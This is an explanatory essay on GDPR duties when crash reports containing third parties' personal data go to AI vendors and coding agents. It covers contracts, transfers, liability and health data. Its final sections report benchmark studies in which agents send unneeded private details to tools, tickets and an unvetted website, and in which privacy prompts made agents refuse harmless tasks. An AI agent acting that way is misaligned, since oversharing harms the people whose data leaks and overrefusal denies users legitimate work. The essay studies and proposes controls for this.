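The EDPB says such difficulties don't relieve controllers of responsibility. This is harsh on small customers, but the duty to identify companies is reasonable, since suppliers can handle most of this by keeping good lists. The duty to verify them is harder to defend in practice. A small employer will mostly rely on certificates and the developer's assurances, which the EDPB allows unless the risk is high or something looks wrong. The easiest way to reduce the burden is to keep notes out of the logs.

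### The clauses that decide the matter

An enterprise agreement usually consists of a main contract and a data processing agreement. Someone who wants to know whether the developer may send Ana's report to an AI vendor has to read both.

The stated purpose and the instructions matter most. A purpose such as "to provide and support the app" covers Use A (finding the cause of one crash), and probably Use B (sorting all reports by cause) if the developer keeps each customer's details separate. It doesn't obviously cover Use C, in which the developer keeps reports to test its own AI tool.

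The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Mobius Solutions €1 million, partly for using a customer's data without instruction. Mobius, an Israeli company, was a processor that ran personalised advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer. It copied data about Deezer's users and used it to improve its own service. Mobius argued that this was part of performing the contract, because Deezer would benefit from a better service. According to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), no clause authorised that use without Deezer's prior instruction.

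The developer could make almost the same argument for Use C, since a better debugging tool would help Ana's employer too. The developer would need a clear clause or instruction before keeping the reports.

Some suppliers write that permission into their standard terms. In supplemental terms for Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, the customer "instructs" Salesforce to use the customer's data to train models for features the customer has access to. The terms also cover improving those features and developing products. The word "instructs" makes Salesforce look like a processor, but if Ana's employer agreed to such terms without noticing the clause, it is hard to argue that the employer decided on the training.

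The list of subprocessors may also cover fewer people than a customer expects. In Sentry's *Data Processing Addendum*, a subprocessor can be an affiliate or another outside party, but not an employee or contractor, so a contractor who reads Ana's report for Sentry wouldn't appear on the list. The version of the addendum posted for Codecov, a code-testing product that Sentry owns, applies only where Sentry acts as a processor, so a customer can't rely on it when Sentry acts as a controller.

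Confidentiality clauses commonly let a supplier share information with subcontractors that need it and have accepted similar duties. An AI vendor on business terms may qualify, but a chat assistant in an engineer's personal account almost certainly won't. Confidentiality also covers more than personal data. A stack trace with no names in it can still reveal an unreleased product or the layout of the customer's network.

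Customers increasingly add clauses about AI. Badenhope's *How Sentry's Seer AI Agent passes legal review* lists what Sentry's lawyers require from AI suppliers. A supplier must use the data only to provide the service, and may not train on it or share it without express consent. It must also let administrators control training and match Sentry's promises to its customers about deletion and storage location. The checklist is partly marketing, because Badenhope wrote it to persuade other companies' lawyers to approve Seer, Sentry's debugging agent. But a developer could reasonably apply it to every AI vendor it uses, including Sentry.

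The developer must also be able to keep its promises if a supplier changes its terms. Codecov's *Terms of Service* allow Sentry to make some changes before a subscription ends. The only remedy for a customer that objects is to leave and get a refund for the remaining time. A developer that has promised Ana's employer the same conditions for three years would have to find another supplier or ask the employer to accept the new terms.

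### How a lawful transfer can break a contract

Suppose the developer's data processing agreement gives it general authorisation to use subprocessors. The developer announces that it will use an AI vendor to diagnose crashes, and Ana's employer doesn't object. The vendor acts only on instructions and deletes each report within 30 days. The transfer could well be lawful under the GDPR.

But the main contract contains another clause: "Supplier will not enter Customer Data into a generative AI system without Customer's written approval." Not objecting to a new subprocessor isn't written approval, so the developer has probably broken the contract. The developer might be able to argue that the data processing agreement takes precedence, if the contract ranks the documents that way.

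If the report contains personal data, the clause may also count as one of the employer's instructions, in which case ignoring it would breach the GDPR as well. If the developer has removed all personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to the report, but the ban still does. The employer could end the contract or claim damages for a breach, but a data protection authority would have no reason to get involved.

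A contract with someone other than the customer can cause the same problem. Say Ana's employer reports crashes in a Slack channel, and the developer's support app reads the messages through Slack's API. Slack's API terms and developer policy are a contract with the developer, who has to follow them even if the employer wants an AI to read the messages.

In December 2024, Slack (2024) made explicit that developers may not use data their apps collect to train a large language model. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced stronger limits on how other companies' apps may store, use and share data. The new limits applied to new apps immediately and to existing apps from June 30, 2025.

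National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) lists bans on exporting data in bulk, keeping lasting copies or indexes, and using the data in large language models. It notes that many customers had relied on outside apps to copy and index their Slack data. The ban on lasting copies would complicate Use C even without training, because a test set is a lasting copy.

It is less clear whether the developer may put a single message into a prompt for Use A. National Law Review describes a ban on "usage" in language models, while Slack's 2024 notice mentioned only training. The developer should settle this with Slack before building the feature. In October, Slack (2025) clarified that its section on distributing apps outside an organisation doesn't apply to apps that customers build for internal use. Ana's employer may therefore be able to build a tool that its supplier can't.

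### Sentry's change of terms

Sentry learned in early 2024 that customers care whether their data is used to fix faults or to develop products. For more than ten years, it had used the data customers sent it only for troubleshooting and checking that features worked. *AI, Privacy and Terms of Service Updates* announced new terms that would let Sentry use that data for "analytics and product development", including training AI features. The terms were to apply to new customers from February 3, 2024, and to existing ones when they renewed.

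Customers objected, and Sentry postponed the change indefinitely. It said in its *Terms of Service Update* that it mainly wanted to train internal models to group and rank errors, and that it hadn't considered how many uses needed consent. It promised to ask permission before using identifiable customer data for features shared with other customers. Sentry counted stack traces as identifiable data, even those made up entirely of open-source code.

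Sentry's final terms, posted on February 12 and effective April 12, require a customer's authorisation for any purpose beyond providing the service to that customer. The exception is non-identifying data, which Sentry may use to develop products.

Sentry's current settings let a customer authorise the company to use error messages, stack traces, timing records and records of what users clicked to improve its products. Administrators can also turn off generative AI for the whole organisation.

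These settings protect the developer, who is Sentry's customer in this chain. Ana's employer may never see them. As a processor, the developer can't give Sentry more freedom than the employer gave the developer. So an administrator who authorises product improvement without checking the employer's contract could put the developer in the same position as Mobius.

Sentry also moved OpenAI from a separate agreement to its general list of subprocessors. In 2024, OpenAI wasn't one of Sentry's default subprocessors, so even customers with a data processing agreement had to sign an amendment before Sentry sent their data to OpenAI. A developer that refused the amendment should check whether its refusal still has any effect.

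### Microsoft adds Anthropic

Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models shows how much can depend on a default setting. At first, business customers had to accept Anthropic's terms and data processing agreement to use Claude in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic its subprocessor, so Microsoft's data protection terms applied instead. It turned the models on by default for most business customers but left them off by default in the EU, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries and the UK. The EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA, didn't cover Claude.

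Microsoft added a separate setting for Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and turned it on by default for organisations in the EU, EFTA and the UK that joined after March 25, 2026. With the setting on, data was processed outside the EU Data Boundary.

On November 5, Lamanna (2026), the executive in charge of Copilot, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would move Claude inside the boundary by the end of the year. Lamanna described the main setting as off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog (2026) reported in *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would turn the setting on there on December 9 unless an administrator had disabled it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that UK customers are due to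 get the same default that day.

| | Outside Europe | EU and EFTA | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main setting from January 2026** | On for most business customers | Off | Off |
| **Word, Excel and PowerPoint setting, for organisations that joined after March 25, 2026** | Doesn't apply | On | On |
| **Main setting from December 9, 2026 (planned)** | On for most business customers | On unless an administrator has disabled it | On |
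| **Claude models that require data retention** | Off | Off | Off |

For the models in the last row, Microsoft instead describes Anthropic as an independent processor under Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft's data processing agreement doesn't cover the data that Anthropic keeps. Anthropic can therefore be either Microsoft's subprocessor or a direct supplier to the customer, depending on which Claude model an employee picks.

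Suppose the app's developer is in Vienna and keeps its customers' support files in Microsoft 365. If its administrator does nothing before December 9, its staff will be able to open Ana's logs in Copilot and have Claude read them. The developer would need the employer's authorisation for Anthropic, even though Microsoft made the change. An administrator who isn't sure should turn the setting off until someone has checked the contracts.

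Microsoft has chosen a more cautious default for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services and is closer to Ana's case. For customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK, the agent uses OpenAI's models by default, and Anthropic's only if the customer chooses them. Microsoft warns that choosing Anthropic may mean processing prompts, answers and the agent's analysis in the United States.

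### Sending the report outside the EU

If a company in the chain sends Ana's report outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply. Letting someone there read the report remotely can count as a transfer too. The employer decides whether to allow transfers. The EDPB expects the employer to know which data will go where, and why, before the developer engages a new company.

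Some countries have an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that their data protection is good enough. The employer then only has to check that the decision is in force and covers this transfer. The Commission adopted one for the EU–US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, and it covers only American companies that have joined the framework. Without such a decision, the companies need another safeguard, usually the Commission's standard contractual clauses. They must also assess whether local laws, such as those on government access to data, would undermine that safeguard.

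Where logs are stored doesn't determine whether a supplier may pass them on. Sentry says a customer's data stays in the region the customer selects, but it lists only the United States as the location for Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that chose EU storage should ask whether any AI feature it uses sends data to either company.

Contracts sometimes let a vendor depart from the employer's instructions if a "law or binding order of a governmental body" requires it. The EDPB doesn't consider this wording unlawful in itself. But the wording doesn't make a foreign order, like the one that required OpenAI to preserve its chat logs, an instruction from the employer, and the vendor must still comply with the GDPR.

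### Who is liable if nobody authorised the transfer

If the developer sends Ana's report to an AI vendor that her employer never authorised, Ana can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for any damage the infringement caused her, including distress. She can claim from her employer as controller. She can also claim from the developer, because a processor is liable when it acts against the controller's lawful instructions or breaches duties that the GDPR places on processors.

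If both companies are responsible for the same damage, Ana can recover the full amount from either, and the company that pays can claim back the other's share. A company escapes liability only if it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible. The employer would have a better chance of proving this if it had checked the developer's suppliers and clearly forbidden the transfer.

Article 28(4) makes the developer fully liable to the employer if one of its subprocessors fails to meet its data protection obligations. Datadog similarly accepts liability in its agreement for its subprocessors' acts and omissions. But many commercial contracts cap damages, so the developer may owe the employer more than it can recover from a large AI vendor.

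Authorities can fine processors as well as controllers. Article 83 sets a maximum of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on processors. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for breaching the transfer rules or the basic principles, which include purpose limitation. Most fines, including Mobius's, are far smaller.

A company can't easily escape responsibility by blaming its staff. Mobius argued that employees had copied Deezer's data without management's knowledge. PPC Land reports that the CNIL's committee still held the company responsible for checking what the employees it supervised did. A developer whose engineer pastes Ana's report into a private chat account would probably be held responsible too.

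### Is it a data breach that someone has to report?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An engineer who pastes Ana's report into a private account against company policy has probably caused one, because the developer has lost control of a copy.

The answer is less certain if the developer deliberately sent the report through its business account but forgot to get the employer's authorisation. The transfer was unlawful, but the developer's security may have worked as intended. One can argue that any unauthorised disclosure shows a failure of organisational security. But the definition would then cover almost every unlawful transfer, and the words "breach of security" would add very little.

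The developer shouldn't resolve this on its own. Article 33 requires a processor to notify the controller of a breach without undue delay, and the employer, as controller, must decide what to do next. It has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it generally has to tell the people affected too. A stack trace that a vendor deleted the same day probably doesn't need reporting, but Ben's appointment might if it went to an account with training switched on.

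The contract may require notice even if the GDPR doesn't. Slack, for example, expects developers to report security incidents and known breaches of its terms that could affect customers or users. A developer that put Slack messages into a language model in breach of those terms could have to notify both Slack and the employer.

### Getting every copy deleted

When the contract ends and the employer wants its data deleted, the developer has to pass the request to Sentry, which must pass it on to the AI vendor, which must pass it on to the cloud host. Each company may delete logs and backups on its own schedule, so the employer should ask for the date by which the last copy will be gone.

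Mobius kept a copy of data on more than 46 million Deezer users after its contract with Deezer ended. It stored the copy outside its main systems, alongside other customers' data, and the Deezer data later appeared on the dark web. According to Inside Privacy, Mobius didn't delete the copy until October 2023, almost three years after the contract ended and 11 months after the CNIL learned of the breach. The CNIL treated the delay as an aggravating factor.

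Copies that nobody has listed are the hardest to delete. The developer may find Ana's report in its database and in Sentry, but miss the test that a coding agent wrote from it or the transcript on an engineer's laptop. A record of each report sent to an AI, including the tool and account used, would make these copies much easier to find.

Sentry promises that when a customer deletes data, it will automatically remove that data from its machine learning models too. In 2024, it described using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and promised to delete them along with the original text. That is feasible for embeddings stored separately in a database, but a developer that has authorised training should ask Sentry how it would remove data from a trained model before promising Ana's employer that all the data has been deleted.

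## What about people in the report who never agreed?

Two of the log lines in Ana's report quote her note about Ben's medical appointment. Ben doesn't know that the report exists.

Ana didn't break the law by writing the note, because the GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely personal or household activities. But under Recital 18 it does apply to companies that provide the means for those activities, so the developer is responsible for Ben's data in the reports it collects.

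### Why Ana can't agree for Ben

Consent under the GDPR has to come from the person the data is about. Ana can consent to the use of her own e-mail address, but not to the use of Ben's appointment. Even if Ben had asked her to write it down, he would have agreed only to a note on a friend's laptop, not to its inclusion in a crash report.

The CJEU reasoned similarly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), its 2023 judgment on how Facebook linked users' accounts with data from other websites and apps. The GDPR lifts its ban on using sensitive data if someone has "manifestly made public" that data, but the court held that this exception covers only data about the person who published it. So the developer couldn't rely on it for Ben's appointment even if Ana had posted her note online.

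Contract doesn't work as a legal basis either, because Ben has no contract with the developer. Three of the other bases cover legal duties, threats to someone's life and tasks in the public interest. Fixing a notes app is none of these, so the only basis left is legitimate interests.

### The legitimate-interests test

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests set out three conditions, and a controller must meet all of them:

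- The controller or someone else has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly articulated and present.
- The controller needs the data for that interest, because no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well.
- The interests, rights and freedoms of the person concerned don't outweigh that interest.

The EDPB warns controllers not to choose legitimate interest as their legal basis just because it looks less demanding. They should assess the conditions and document the result before they start processing the data. In *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, Wery (2026) considers the final guidelines, which the EDPB adopted on November 10, more flexible than its earlier position but still ambiguous in places.

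In Use A (finding the cause of Ana's crash), the developer easily meets the first condition. In the Meta case, the CJEU accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, and fixing a crash is a stronger one.

The second condition is harder to meet for Ben's data. The court reads it together with data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the data its purpose requires. The stack trace meets that standard, but the lines about Ben usually don't, because an engineer or an AI can find the bug without knowing that he has an appointment. One exception is a crash caused by an unusual character in the note. The developer would then need that character, but could replace the rest of the note with meaningless letters.

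On the third condition, one brief reading by an AI whose vendor then deletes the report has little effect on Ben. But a person's interests may outweigh the developer's when that person doesn't reasonably expect the processing, and Ben doesn't expect any. If the note had been about Ana's ten-year-old daughter, the developer would have to give the child's interests particular weight. Overall, the developer can probably justify Use A for the technical parts of the report but will struggle to justify sending the two lines about Ben.

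In Use D, the vendor may well have a legitimate interest in training a better general model, but it doesn't need Ben's appointment for that. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, suggest that companies consider synthetic data (artificial data that stands in for real records) before collecting personal data for training.

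The balance is also much worse for the vendor. In the Meta case, the court doubted that product improvement could outweigh the interests of Facebook's own users, given the scale and impact of the processing and what users could expect. Ben isn't even a user, and he can't object to training he doesn't know about. Use D therefore fails the second and third conditions.

### The duty to tell Ben

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets someone's personal data from another source. The developer must tell the person the data concerns who it is, why and on what legal basis it is using the data, what types of data it has, who receives the data and where the data came from.

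It must do this within a reasonable time, and within a month at the latest. If it plans to disclose the data to another recipient, it must inform the person no later than the first disclosure. An error tracker can start an AI analysis automatically, so the deadline for telling Ben could pass before anyone at the developer has opened the report.

Ben, like Ana, needs this information to exercise his other rights. An Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, made the same point in a case about COVID-19 certificates (C-169/23).

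But the developer knows Ben only by his first name and can't contact him. Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to inform someone where doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Recital 62 lists archiving, research and statistics as typical cases, and the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as relevant factors. Fixing crashes isn't one of the typical cases, but the list isn't exhaustive. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB accepts that companies collecting training data may not have to inform everyone individually, depending on how they design the process.

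The argument for the exception is strong in Ben's case. To notify every bystander, the developer would have to search all its logs for people and work out who they are, which would intrude on them far more than leaving the lines unread. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller also needn't collect extra information about people just to comply with the regulation.

The exception is weaker if the log contains Ben's e-mail address, because the developer could then write to him. But the developer would have to tell him that the data came from someone else's app, and Ben could probably guess whose. Ana may not want him to know what she writes about him. A developer that receives thousands of reports a day could reasonably conclude that such messages would do more harm than good.

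A developer that relies on the exception must still protect the person's interests, including by making the information public. For example, it could state in its privacy notice that crash reports may quote users' notes about other people and that an AI vendor analyses the reports. Ben is unlikely to read the privacy notice of an app he doesn't use. But if Ana tells him what happened, he can ask the developer for his data and provide enough detail for it to find her report.

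### When the data is about health

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. A controller needs such an exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Legitimate interests isn't among the exceptions, so the developer could pass the three-part test and still have no right to use the lines about Ben.

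None of the exceptions applies. Ben hasn't given explicit consent or made his appointment public, and the other exceptions cover matters such as medical care, employment law and legal claims.

A CJEU ruling in a Lithuanian case, C-184/20, from August 2022 leaves the developer limited room to argue that an appointment reveals little about Ben's health. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce both people's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing data from which people can deduce such facts falls under Article 9.

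The court also considered whether health data needs a more direct link, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health. It rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data also uses the word "reveal". So "Ben, oncology, Tuesday" would almost certainly count as health data, and "Ben, fourth floor, Tuesday" might too if someone could work out that the fourth floor is the cancer ward.

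The CJEU extended this protection in the Meta judgment, holding that Article 9's ban applies whether the information concerns a user or someone else, whether or not it is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Article 9 therefore still applies to a developer that only wanted the stack trace.

The court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item makes it unlawful to process the whole set, unless an exception applies. The EDPB repeated this in its 2024 draft on legitimate interests, in a passage Korff (2024) quoted in his response. On this reading, two lines about Ben could make all 200 lines of the log unlawful to use, and perhaps the rest of the report too.

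This is a particular problem for free text. A developer can leave out a database field labelled "diagnosis", but a log line may quote anything a user has typed. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* warns online traders that telling ordinary items from sensitive ones can be complex. Traders at least know what they sell, while the developer of a notes app doesn't know what its users will write. If the app has thousands of users and logs their notes, it is bound to log something sensitive.

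The developer's best answer to the rule on mixed data is that it can separate the items. It wrote the code that produces the log, so it can record "note 4127 failed to save" without the note's text. But that control also makes it harder to excuse a developer that logs the text anyway.

A developer also can't easily argue that the user put the data there. The law firm Schjødt describes a CJEU ruling on Russmedia, whose platform carried a user's advertisement containing another person's data. The court held the platform responsible, partly because Russmedia determined how advertisements appeared and had given itself extensive rights to use their content. Russmedia published the data, which is much worse than sending it to an AI vendor under contract. But like Russmedia, the developer has control over the data, since it decides what its reports contain and who receives them.

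### The Irish statement of December 2026

The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises many of the world's largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of December 4, 2026 addressed people in Ben's position.

The statement concerns AI agents that people connect to their e-mail or direct messages. An agent with this access can also read what other people have written to its user. The authority believes those people probably do not know that their correspondent uses an agent or that it may process their data.

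Several companies had planned to train their models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The authority says they have now clearly committed not to. It calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and considers it incompatible with the GDPR.

Its position on special categories of data is less absolute, barring companies from using such data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies have committed not to use it, and discussions with the companies continue.

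The statement doesn't name the companies, list the commitments or explain the legal reasoning in detail. It came out of discussions with the companies and isn't a formal decision. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the authority's supervision as voluntary engagement, separate from its formal inquiries. Still, the authority promises further action if companies break their commitments.

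The Data Protection Commission had been less categorical about LinkedIn's plan to train on its members' data. According to its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), it identified risks in the plan and made recommendations to the company. LinkedIn's members at least have an account with the company, whereas people who write to an agent's user may have no relationship with the agent's provider.

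The statement is strong evidence that a regulator would object to Use D. Ana's note isn't a message, so it may not count as a private communication, but it is just as private and Ben knows just as little about it. A crash report from an email or chat app could contain messages, and would be an even closer match.

The authority's statement covers only training, so it doesn't settle Use A, in which an AI reads a report to find a fault. It also doesn't settle Use C, in which the developer keeps reports to test its own AI tool, unless the developer starts training the tool on them.

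### The case that the risk is small

Many engineers would find all this out of proportion. They have always come across stray personal details in logs and ignored them because they were looking for a bug. An AI that reads Ana's report for the same reason isn't searching for Ben, and if the vendor deletes the report soon afterwards, it is hard to see how he is worse off. If the strict reading of Article 9 were right, a company could hardly run an e-mail server or a backup without breaking the law.

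This view has some legal support. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), the CJEU held that the ban on using sensitive data applies to a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine can't check every web page before indexing it. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) describes it as surprising that nobody has established which exception Google was relying on.

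The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a company collects incidentally while scraping the web to train AI. The company must take measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data and assess each case separately. But the draft covers data from public sources outside the company, and a developer has far more control over its own logs than a scraper has over the web.

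KIberblick describes the Council of the EU's proposed exception for incidental special-category data as covering training. The exception could therefore help a vendor that trains on Ana's report more than one that only uses it to look for the bug.

For the practical view to hold in Ana's case, several things would have to be true:

- The developer has taken reasonable steps to keep users' text out of its logs. If it routinely records whole notes, Ben's appointment isn't there by accident.
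- The AI doesn't use the lines about Ben or repeat them in its answer. A diagnosis that quotes them could carry his appointment into a bug ticket that the developer keeps for years.
- Everyone who holds a copy deletes it soon, including the error tracker, the AI vendor and the engineer with a chat history.
- Nobody trains a model on the report, and the engineer doesn't send it to the vendor as feedback.
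- Anyone who notices the lines removes them and doesn't pass them on.

A developer with sparse logs and a zero-retention agreement could meet all of these conditions, but an engineer who pastes the report into a personal account with training switched on would fail to meet at least two.

Meeting them would help the developer in the balancing test, and a regulator with limited time would probably prioritize other cases. But it wouldn't give the developer an exception under Article 9. Unless the CJEU extends its search-engine reasoning to logs, the developer has no clear legal ground for sending Ben's appointment to anyone, however briefly the recipient keeps it.

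## What changes when the recipient is an agent?

If an engineer copies Ana's stack trace into a single call to a model with no tools, the model receives only the text the engineer chose. The engineer can delete the two lines about Ben first, and the developer knows which company received the rest.

An agent works in a loop until its task is finished. The developer's software sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as "search the logs" or "open a file". The model replies with the name of a tool and the text to pass to it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next tool. The engineer controls only the first input. After that, the model's choices determine what it reads and who receives parts of it, because whoever runs a tool receives the text the model passes to that tool.

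The developer therefore has to ask about purpose and recipients at every step.

### Ana's report, step by step

Suppose an engineer gives a coding agent the ticket for Ana's crash and tells it to "find the cause and fix it". The agent uses an outside vendor's model under a business contract that makes the vendor a processor.

The agent starts by reading the ticket, so the vendor receives Ana's report and anything staff have written underneath it, such as a note that she has e-mailed twice. This is Use A (finding the cause of one crash), so the original purpose covers it. The developer still has no clear legal ground for sending the lines about Ben, but that is the fault of whoever put them in the ticket.

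Next, the agent queries the log store, a database of logs from the developer's servers and from other people's crash reports. It could request lines with the same error code, or everything recorded about Ana's account in the past month. Either way, the results go to the vendor. The narrow query is close to Use B (sorting all reports by cause), because it returns data about other users with the same fault. The broad query still serves the repair but collects far more data than the repair needs, which is a data minimisation problem. There may also be a purpose problem if the developer collected its server logs for something else, such as detecting break-ins. The developer then has to compare debugging with that purpose, and Ana's crash dialog is irrelevant to the comparison.

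If the logs don't explain the crash, the agent may search the web for the error message, including the file path with Ana's name in it. The search serves the original purpose, but including her name doesn't help. Under the AEPD's guidance, an outside service has no role in data protection law if it receives no personal data and can't link the request to a user. If the agent sends it personal data as part of the developer's work, the AEPD generally treats the service as a processor, so the developer needs a contract with it. A search company that keeps queries to improve its own product would be hard to classify as a processor.

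Say the agent then finds a free website that decodes log files and uploads all 200 lines, which may well help to find the bug. *ArguShield* (2026) describes this type of failure, where a tool call is valid and completes the task but releases details that the task doesn't justify. A company the developer has never heard of now has the details of Ben's appointment, under terms that nobody at the developer has read. The agent may even have accepted those terms, and the AEPD warns that agents can give consent or enter into contracts on an organisation's behalf. "Fix this problem" could cover sending a few lines to a tool the developer has checked, but not giving the whole log to a company that may use it as it likes.

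The agent now finds the bug. The app can't handle an unusual character in a note. The agent writes a fix, a test and a description of the change, which go to the company that hosts the code and to every engineer with access, or to the public if the app is open source. The fix needs no personal data, and the test can put the character in an invented note. The description is riskier because it is free text, and the easiest way to explain the bug is to quote the log line that shows it. The original purpose covers repairing the app, but not publishing the sentence about Ben in that log line.

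Finally, the agent saves a memory, a note for use in later tasks. "The database code fails on unusual characters" is useful and identifies nobody. A memory with Ana's e-mail address and file path might help if she reports another crash, but it keeps her data after this crash is fixed. The vendor receives the memory if it hosts the agent's storage, and other engineers' agents may read it. The purpose Ana was told about doesn't cover personal data in the memory, because the memory is meant for other tasks.

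### How often agents disclose too much

A careful agent could avoid most of these disclosures. Several research groups have tested whether agents leave out private details that a task doesn't need. The tests used invented people and involved no attacker.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks using working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss changes. Each task came with a chat, e-mail thread or note that contained the information the agent needed, plus private details it didn't need. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change, and in its comment it included a detail from the chat that a colleague called Rachel would be away.

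The researchers then added a prompt that told the agents not to use irrelevant private details and showed them examples.

| Model | Leaks before the prompt | Leaks after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
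| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The prompt reduced leaks for every model, but agents also completed fewer tasks, mostly because they refused harmless requests. Most of the improvement was in forum posts. Before the prompt was added, at least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a post, and in 18 afterwards. For GitLab issues, the number fell only from 14 of 16 to 9, and for GitLab comments it rose from 10 of 20 to 11. A coding agent working on Ana's crash would mostly write issues and comments. Using another model to filter the material before the task, or the output after it, worked poorly.

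Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models appear more careful when asked whether they would share a detail than when they act. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the "privacy scores" given for the agents in this comparison match their task completion rates. With the privacy scores reported elsewhere in the paper, the gap is large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the two Llama models did better when acting than when asked.

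All of those models are old. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 2,150 tasks that each required several tools. They labelled which private facts each tool needed. In a hospital visit, for example, the payment tool needs the patient's type of insurance but not the symptoms. They then measured how often an agent sent a fact to a tool that didn't need it, as a share of its opportunities to do so.

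On the 1,150 tasks written for the study, this share ranged from 16.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 28.6% for GLM 5.1, with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both at about 18%. The average was 21.6% for coding tasks and 29.8% for IT helpdesks. The share was highest, at 51.4%, when agents wrote tickets. More than 80% of the free-text descriptions, messages and work notes that agents filled in contained at least one fact that the recipient didn't need. A developer that removes the e-mail field from its ticket form but keeps the description box therefore still leaves agents a major way to disclose unneeded facts.

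The figure for tickets partly reflects a strict standard. In doubtful cases, Hu and colleagues allowed a general ticket to contain little more than the status, priority, routing and next step, and many engineers would reasonably want more. The agents also didn't see the labels, so the study shows what they do when nobody has told them the rules.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested the newest models in these experiments. It ran 12 agents on 936 tasks in 11 workplace and consumer applications, including Gmail, Slack and Atlassian's tools. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that runs the model in a loop. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least one protected detail in 32.5% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw in 36.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework in 94.4%. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks.

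These aren't estimates of how often agents leak in everyday use. The researchers worded the tasks to tempt agents into including too much, for example by asking for a briefing that makes sense on its own. They also kept only the tasks on which another agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked.

A developer can't judge an agent by its model alone. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. Ability isn't a reliable guide either, and *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports differences in leakage of more than 80 points between agents that were about equally good at their tasks. A single clean test isn't very reassuring, because an agent that handles every crash will run many times. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share that leaked at least once was 4 to 19 points higher than in a single run.

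Agents were better at protecting obviously sensitive details. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. They may therefore protect a password in Ana's log better than her file path. They also leaked health data less often than most other kinds, which helps Ben if the note says "oncology" but may not if it only says "fourth floor".

None of these three experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Newer models may well do better, but a developer shouldn't rely on a prompt to limit what they disclose. According to *GapLeak* (2026), telling web agents to use only the data they are entitled to reduces disclosure only partly and lowers task success, because the agents can still access the other data.

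### Limiting what the agent can reach

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance focuses largely on controls outside the model. For each kind of work, the organisation should define which services and data stores an agent may use, and enforce that restriction. It can keep a list of approved internal and external services and block all others, which would have prevented the upload to the log-decoding website.

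An approved tool can still receive too much, so the AEPD also suggests checking what the agent passes to it. If a rigid format limits the log search to an error code and a time window, the agent can't use it to request a month of Ana's activity. A filter could remove file paths from web searches. For riskier tools, the organisation can require a person's approval, and an automatic cut-off can stop an agent that starts to read or send data in bulk.

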